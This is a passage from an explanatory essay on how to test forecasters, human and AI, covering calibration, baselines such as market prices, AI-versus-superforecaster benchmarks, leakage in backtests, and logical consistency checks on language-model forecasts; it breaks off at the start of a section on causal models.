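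Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this gap is unavoidable. Any contract that every expert accepts will also be accepted by charlatans who hold certain beliefs, and if experts can't learn anything new, it won't deter any charlatan. Their positive result assumes that forecasters care only about expected money, and that the tester knows the least the expert's research could help and the most it could cost.

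### Keeping discrimination while removing miscalibration

In 2022, Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration without losing expertise. Someone who adopts a Foster–Vohra strategy must ignore what they know about the weather. Calibeating keeps the original grouping of days but replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on past days that had the same forecast.

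Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones. The forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but each forecast is off by 25 percentage points, so the Brier score is 1/16. After the first two days, the calibeating forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even ones, and makes no more errors. In the long run, calibeating does at least as well as perfect recalibration on any sequence of outcomes, even an adversarial one. However, the calibeating forecaster must see the original forecast first, learn every outcome, and work with a limited set of forecast values.

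The revised forecasts may still be miscalibrated, because past frequencies can differ from later ones. Foster and Hart therefore give a second, randomised method that also guarantees calibration, and they extend both methods to several forecasters at once. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can use calibeating to repair poor calibration, but doing so doesn't expose an ignorant forecaster. Poor discrimination is much harder for an outsider to fix.

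### How serious is the problem in practice?

The strategies for passing without knowledge need quick feedback. A forecaster who answers 200 questions in January that all resolve in December has no outcomes to react to while making the forecasts. The strategies can also take a long time to work, as Hart's figure of 1,000 days for an error of 10 points suggests.

More importantly, they don't guarantee discrimination. If it rains at random on half of all days, Pomatto's forecaster, who switches between 25% and 75%, has an expected Brier score of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no discrimination would only match the base-rate forecaster, who scored worse than the sign-reader in the 200 towns.

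Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Sandroni's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only tests that pass a true expert whatever process generates the outcomes. A test that requires a Brier score of 0.2 or lower can fail a true expert. If rain is a fair coin toss, even a forecaster who knows this expects a score of 0.25 and would probably fail. The tester can stop ignorant forecasters from passing, but will also fail some experts whose subject is unpredictable.

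### Calibration without knowledge in language models

Language models can also stay calibrated in a new field where they can't tell true claims from false ones. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each question gives a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, and asks for the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. Each area has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and half of the hypotheses are true.

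Without special training, Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. But its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was 0.277, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Adjusting the probabilities with a formula fitted to other outcomes in the same area improved the score to 0.200 and barely changed how well the model ranked hypotheses.

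The researchers also trained Qwen3, an open model, with a proper scoring rule. To see what carries over to a new area, they trained versions on two of the three areas and tested each on the third. The table compares these with the untrained model and with a version trained on all three. Lower miscalibration and higher discrimination are better.

| Area left out of training | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Share of improvement kept |
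|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Miscalibration | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 86% |
| Drugs | Discrimination | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 10% |
| Essential genes | Miscalibration | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 64% |
| Essential genes | Discrimination | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0% |
| Genetic variants | Miscalibration | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 58% |
| Genetic variants | Discrimination | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −7% |

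Most of the improvement in calibration carried over to the new area, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination did. The 10% for drugs could be due to chance, and for genetic variants discrimination got slightly worse. The Brier scores in the new areas were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so only the model tested on essential genes for the first time, which scored 0.234, clearly beat it.

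Igoe and colleagues point out that calibration may have carried over to the third area because true and false hypotheses were evenly split there too. A model could have learned from the first two areas that about half of all hypotheses are true. In a field where only 10% were true, a model that kept its forecasts near 50% would have a miscalibration of about 0.16, higher than the untrained model's in any of the three areas.

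## Does a good score show that the forecaster added knowledge of its own?

Anyone can say 50% every time, so a forecaster who beats that baseline may still know very little. A forecaster's skill therefore depends on which baseline the tester chooses. With Brier scores, the formula is

skill = 1 − *B*/*B*₀,

where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*₀ is the baseline's. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who only matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. The table shows the skill of four forecasters from the 200 towns against three baselines. The last baseline is the sign-reader, who only looks at whether the water is cloudy.

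| Forecaster | Against always 50% | Against the base rate | Against the sign-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 16% | 0 | −24% |
| Storyteller | −64% | −95% | −141% |
| Mechanism | 32% | 19% | 0 |
| Overconfident mechanism | 0 | −19% | −47% |

The mechanism forecaster knows what causes outbreaks, but has no skill against the sign-reader, because cloudiness predicts them equally well.

### Choosing the baseline

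Always forecasting the base rate is easy to beat, but it scores better than always saying 50%. In a tournament for AI forecasters that Metaculus ran in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, close to the 70% or so on its main site. Someone who knew only the site's usual rate could have said 30% every time and scored about 0.222, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The tester should take the base rate from earlier questions, because forecasters don't know the frequency in the test itself.

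For many questions, a simple statistical model is a fairer baseline. For example, to forecast whether a share price will be higher in a month, a short program can count how often the price rose in past months.

Prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are much harder to beat because they combine what many traders know. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, researchers compared forecasts for about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms with the outcomes. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some high-stakes areas. A forecaster could beat a biased price just by correcting the bias, as in calibeating, without knowing anything about the events.

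The baseline can also be other forecasters. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared the start-up's forecasts of company earnings with Wall Street estimates, and the start-up won 40 times out of 50. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of winning that often would be about 1 in 80,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But companies tend to report slightly higher earnings than analysts expect. If three quarters of them did so, a rule that added one cent to every estimate would win about 37 times out of 50. Comparing the start-up's forecasts with analysts' estimates corrected in this way would better test whether it knew something about the companies.

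### Parity with superforecasters

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, forecasters see the market price from the day the organisers built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Entrants to the main leaderboard may also search the web and combine several models.

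The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. He points out that someone who was always on the right side, but only ever with 68.9% confidence, would also score 68.9. Superforecasters are therefore well ahead of guesswork and a long way from certainty.

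In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The gap between the superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain it. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone.

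These p-values don't prove parity, because the record may be too short to reveal a difference. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute admits the same weakness. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It also doubts that all market questions require judgment about novel events, because one of the institute's examples was whether Messi would score more World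 Cup goals than Ronaldo.

Another objection is that the comparison was unfair to the AI systems. A reader pointed out that *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier ForecastBench update from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared single models with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several models.

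New human forecasts would settle much of this dispute. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in October Harford wrote that it was still gathering forecasts. When Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans, he still relied on the July result. The institute doesn't seem to have published results from the new round by early December.

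Matching superforecasters also means less on subjects where superforecasters do badly. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one, and Alexander presents this as one of many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress.

### Bots against professionals

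Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving AI systems (bots) and its own professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots made their forecasts in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them to prevent copying. It chose a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through lucky answers in the comparison itself.

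It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The table shows the average scores. The summer averages come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
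|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The spring interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how far apart the teams could be. It ranges from the bots giving actual outcomes about 5% less probability than the professionals did to giving them about 2% more. Good Judgment could still cite the large leads of earlier seasons in July because Metaculus did not publish the spring analysis until September.

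The best individual forecasters were still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as a strict test.

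Hiding the professionals' forecasts stopped the bots from copying them, but a bot that searches the web can still find market prices and other people's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put 100% on a rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% gives that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that a forecast of 92% does, so it would take many such decisions to show an advantage.

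### What copying the price would score

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price to start from, so a good score may reflect little knowledge beyond that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged.

Under ForecastBench's own scoring rule, a forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts are due would score 72.3 on market questions. The benchmark subtracts that price's squared error from the forecaster's, so this forecaster would average zero. It then adds back the price's average squared error over all the questions, 0.0769, and converts the result to the index.

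The question displayed a price ten days older than that one. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Someone who copied the displayed price would score 70.9 after adjusting for this difference.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
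| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from a ForecastBench experiment that ran the same models on the same questions with and without showing them the price. Seeing the price improved scores in 29 of 30 runs, but the models would have scored even better by copying it. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by copying the displayed price.

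Dominus also checked which differences could be luck. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions to see how much the average difference from the price varied. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

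With 527 tests, a few entries will look better than the price by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and the one in position *k* must be at most 0.05 × *k*/527. Cassi's 0.004 would pass only if at least 43 entries had p-values of 0.004 or less. None passed, so the analysis found no forecaster that had clearly beaten the price.

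Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two still deserve attention, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high position on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result covers only 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the price's was 0.100.

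Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the more accurate price from the due date. A forecaster who copied the displayed price would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price on average, and over thousands of questions that gap could be statistically significant. So 442 probably overstates how many entries did worse than the displayed price. For the same reason, Cassi and the superforecasters probably improved on the displayed price by more than the test suggests. The due-date price is still a reasonable baseline for entrants who can look up current prices. The random samples also treat the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if many outcomes share a cause.

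Forecasts close to the market price don't show that a forecaster copied it. The correlation with the price was above 0.95 for 77 sets of forecasts and above 0.99 for nine. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where anyone who follows the news is likely to give a similar number. Few entrants publish what information their systems receive, so outsiders can't tell whether a system copied the price or reached a similar number independently. The human forecasters used the price too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

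Comparing the index across dates is also misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. The price's average error had risen by 37% as more questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Dominus recommends reporting the difference from the price instead, because that difference stayed the same.

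### Adding to the price without beating it

A forecaster can lose to the price and still know something that the market doesn't. To test for this, mix the forecast *f* with the price *p*, giving the forecast a weight *w* and the price a weight 1 − *w*. If *B*f and *B*p are their Brier scores, and *D* is the average of (*f* − *p*)², the mixture's Brier score is

(1 − *w*)*B*p + *wB*f − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

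The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts whose errors differ. If the forecaster's score is worse than the price's by less than *D*, a combination that gives the forecaster a small weight scores better than the price alone.

Suppose the price scores 0.077, the forecaster scores 0.087, and the two typically differ by 15 percentage points, so *D* is 0.0225. The forecaster's score is worse by 0.010, which is less than *D*, so the mixture helps. The best weight on the forecaster is about 28%, which lowers the score from 0.077 to about 0.075. A forecaster who copies the price has a *D* of zero and can't improve the price's score at any weight.

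For example, the AIA Forecaster, an AI system from 2025, was less accurate than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, according to its technical report. A tester who tries this should choose the weight on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another, because the best weight for past questions partly reflects luck. Combining them can also improve accuracy just by correcting a bias in the prices, so the tester should first recalibrate the prices on earlier data.

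### Tests on past events

Live questions take time to resolve, so developers often test AI forecasters on events that have already happened, which is called backtesting. The main danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster.

A little leakage can decide a close comparison. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues tested an AI forecaster on 177 past Metaculus questions. It scored 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. They had adjusted the forecaster's probabilities for calibration, but not the crowd's. A forecaster as accurate as the crowd could gain that lead if about four of the answers had leaked to it. Danny Halawi found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions. Web pages with misleading dates may have revealed some answers.

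A language model may have read about the outcome during training, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it. Asking for old lottery numbers, as Pham and Cunningham did, is a weak check for such information, because a model can recall who won an Oscar without recalling a lottery draw.

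The usual remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends. This leaves few questions for a new model, and none that test long-range forecasts. Developers may also train a model further on newer text, so the cutoff date they give isn't always reliable.

**Search results.** A forecaster that searches the web may find pages that someone wrote or edited after the event. Date filters miss some of these, because an article can keep its original date after an update. The developers of the AIA Forecaster estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of its search results. If the leaks were spread at random, a system that read 20 results for each question would retrieve at least one affected page on about 28% of questions, though not every such page would reveal the answer. On past ForecastBench questions the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that could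 be explained by the system knowing fewer than 3% of the answers.

A second model can screen the search results, but it may miss subtle hints of the outcome or remove useful pages. It is safer to let the forecaster search only a stored copy of the web from before the event. Such a copy is expensive to build and may lack pages the forecaster would have found at the time, which would make the forecaster look less accurate than it is.

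**Questions written with hindsight.** The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the forecaster sees no later text. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects resolved questions, and one asks whether a bridge will open before 2030. The answer must be yes unless someone has already cancelled the bridge, because otherwise the question would stay unresolved until 2030. Testers can avoid this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed. They can also use questions that a forecasting site published before the event, though this limits their choice of subjects.

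Live questions avoid all three kinds of leakage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that ForecastBench has no risk of contamination from training data because nobody knows the outcomes when the models forecast. But a new entry must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, and a model that answers a question about 2030 today will probably be out of use before the outcome is known. Live tests are also hard to repeat because the web keeps changing. Simulated worlds, like those in ForecastBench-Sim, avoid both the wait and the leakage, but a model that forecasts well in a simulation may not forecast real events well.

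## What do checks of logical consistency catch, and what do they miss?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, but a tester can ask several related questions today and check whether the answers are consistent. A forecaster who gives an outbreak a probability of 0.6 and no outbreak a probability of 0.5 has made a mistake, whatever happens later.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an outbreak and 0.5 to no outbreak, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay £1. They will buy both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose £0.10 either way. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, they would lose the same amount by selling both tickets for £0.90 and paying out £1.

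A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be offered a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

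A bookmaker can offer a forecaster with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss, but philosophers disagree about whether this makes incoherence irrational. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and the bookmaker could reverse the bets and guarantee the forecaster a profit. A tester doesn't need to settle that dispute, because incoherent probabilities can't all be right even if nobody bets on them.

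### From rules to measurements

Each rule of probability gives the tester a check. In the table, every example breaks the rule beside it.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 1 | Outbreak 0.6, no outbreak 0.5 |
| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same probability | "An outbreak" 0.6, "at least one outbreak" 0.5 |
| Nested deadlines | A later deadline is at least as probable | By June 0.4, by December 0.3 |
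| Conjunction | P(*A* and *B*) is at most the smaller of P(*A*) and P(*B*), and at least P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1 | Flood 0.7, outbreak 0.6, both 0.2 |
| Conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | Flood 0.5, outbreak given a flood 0.6, both 0.4 |
| Weighted average | P(*B*) is the average of P(*B* given *A*) and P(*B* given not *A*), weighted by how likely *A* is | Flood 0.5, outbreak 0.6 with a flood and 0.2 without, 0.5 overall |

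*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compares violations by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per £1 staked. The bettor in the example makes £0.10 on two £1 tickets, or £0.05 per £1. The paper shows that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 below the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5. So at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 5 percentage points or more, and the tester knows this before seeing any outcome.

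This measure gives 0.05 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01 as well, although that mistake seems worse: the forecaster has put the chance of no outbreak at both 11% and 1%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure based on the log score instead. It is the improvement in total log score that someone could guarantee by replacing the forecasts with coherent ones. If the forecaster gives an event *p* and its negation *q*, the guaranteed improvement is

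−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

This value is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, and about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing a check if the value is at least 0.01.

### Testing language models

Paleka and colleagues built on earlier checks by Lukas Fluri and others, and automated the whole process. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, all resolved in mid-2024, and had a language model write logically related ones, such as the negation of a question or the conjunction of two. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the right logical relation, since a badly written negation would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. They then asked the forecaster each question separately.

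Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks on questions from forecasting sites.

Because the outcomes were known, they could also test whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The table shows the correlation between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

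| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This link is partly because better models tend to do better at everything. The error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks together were only slightly more informative than that test. The conditional check was much more informative on both sets of questions, but the study covered few forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck.

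Newer models still make these mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 14 related questions about how much a share price would move the next day. The guaranteed profit per £1 staked ranged from £0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to £0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of the Mistral model's probabilities in a typical set must therefore have been wrong by about 20 points. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which makes the accuracy ranking less reliable.

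Coherence also depends on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the question included an irrelevant note, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence increased most, up to about tenfold, when the note expressed optimism or said that the user's "gut" suggested about 70%. If a note like that pulls the forecasts for an event and its negation towards 70%, they add up to more than 100%. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Testers should therefore ask questions separately if they want to know how a forecaster answers ordinary, separate questions.

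### Does correcting inconsistency improve accuracy?

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that there will be an outbreak and 0.5 that there won't. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 makes them add up to 1 and lowers the sum of their squared errors by 0.005, whether or not there is an outbreak. But if there is one, 0.6 was a better forecast of it than 0.55. Corrections like this improve the set of forecasts as a whole, but may not improve the one someone needs.

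Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to be consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

When two forecasts are inconsistent, the probabilities alone don't show which to trust, so correcting them can make one less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. This correction improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, since that forecast was exactly right.

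Their solution uses the reasons behind the forecasts. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast ForecastBench questions along with related ones. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasons in each group and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded both consistency and accuracy on earlier questions. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 1,587 later questions.

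| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy least, and one of them reduced it. Without the reasons, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 had found while answering different questions. Averaging ten forecasts achieved about 70% of the improvement.

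### Checking revisions

Coherence also limits how a forecaster should change their mind. If someone says 60% today but expects, on average, to say 70% next week, they have a reason to say 70% now. If they are certain to say 70% next week, a bettor can buy a ticket from them today for £0.60 that pays £1 if the event happens, then sell it back next week for £0.70. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, calls a set of bets like this, placed at different times, a diachronic Dutch book.

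A rational forecaster's next probability should equal the current one on average, a condition called the martingale property. New evidence can move the forecast a long way, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecast changes from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

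(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

For a rational forecaster, *p* − *p*′ averages zero whatever *p* is, so the right-hand side also averages zero. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

Their example is a forecast of the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table also includes a forecaster who overreacts to a first head by raising the forecast to 80% instead of 50%.

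| Tosses | Chance | Rational forecasts | Movement | Overreacting forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 25%, 80%, 100% | 0.3425 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 25%, 80%, 0% | 0.9425 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 | | 0.3525 |

The rational forecaster's average movement equals the initial uncertainty, while the overreacting forecaster's exceeds it by 88%. The tester can make this comparison without knowing what the evidence was or how much it should have mattered.

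In extreme cases, the forecasts for a single event are enough to suggest that a forecaster is not rational. If a rational forecaster starts at 50%, the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in the forecast, is at most 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that this sum will exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. Eleven swings between 25% and 75% would exceed it.

They applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. These people's forecasts moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Among people who made many forecasts, the excess in one half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with the excess in the other half, which suggests that it was partly a personal habit. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices during sports matches moved only 4.6% too much, or 1.2% when very small trades were excluded.

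Win probabilities from the baseball website FanGraphs moved about 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin think these probabilities are still well calibrated, because they come from results in similar past games. Calibration doesn't measure how a forecast changes over time, so someone who remembers only the latest piece of evidence can be calibrated every day and still change their mind far too much. But the movement test detects only a tendency to move towards or away from 50%, so it would miss someone who always starts at 50% and predictably moves to 75%.

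A result that combines all the evidence can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

### Do language models revise rationally?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's confidence at each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line relating each change in confidence to the confidence before it. A rational forecaster's line would have a slope of zero. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already favoured.

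When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so two forecasts that started 60 points apart would typically move about 2 points further apart with each step. Steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, the slope was negative in 12 of 18 combinations, but none of the 18 slopes was clearly different from zero.

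*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in five newer models that were choosing laboratory experiments. The models overreacted to new results, most of all to the first batch. The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues gave their models time to think but no new outside evidence.

Akke and colleagues also corrected both kinds of test for errors in reading a model's confidence. If a judge reads that confidence as 75% when it is really 70%, the next change will look 5 points too low. Such errors make even a rational forecaster seem to overreact. Their models still overreacted after the correction. The same errors would have made the slopes in the earlier study look smaller, so they can't explain why the slopes were positive.

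### Coherent but wrong

The storyteller in the 200 towns can pass every check in the first table because the checks only compare probabilities with each other, not with the water.

The storyteller also passes the revision test as long as the forecasts never change. The storyteller fails if the tester adds the outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100%, as Augenblick and Rabin did for the world events. The movement is then the Brier score, 0.41, while the initial uncertainty is 0.09. With a single forecast per event, this is the same comparison as in Spiegelhalter's calibration test, and it requires the outcomes that the tester hoped to do without.

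A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and weighted-average checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to pass without thinking, but a dogmatic forecaster can still pass all of them. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

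Failing a consistency check proves that a forecaster has made an error, though passing is only weak evidence that its forecasts are good. The tester also gets the result immediately, without waiting for the outcome, which matters most for distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by or in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of share price movements on single days two, five and ten years ahead. These were three to four times as incoherent as GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for the next day. Someone planning a dam or a pension fund can use failed checks to reject a forecaster or to find the forecasts that need more work.

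Consistency may become a weaker sign of accuracy once developers train models to pass the checks, since the adjusted GPT-4o-mini became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent search for new checks the forecaster is likely to fail.

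## When does a well-calibrated forecast fail for want of a causal model?

In the 200 towns, the sign-reader and the mechanism forecaster agreed on each town's probability, so both had a Brier score of 0.17. Suppose the contaminated towns install filters that remove the cloudiness but leave the germs. The sign-reader finds clear water everywhere and gives all 200 towns a probability of 0.1. Outbreaks still occur in 60 towns, a frequency of 0.3. The sign-reader's miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.04 and discrimination falls from 0.04 to 0, which worsens the Brier score to 0.25. The mechanism forecaster tests for the contamination itself, so that score stays at 0.17.

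### Seeing clear water and making it clear

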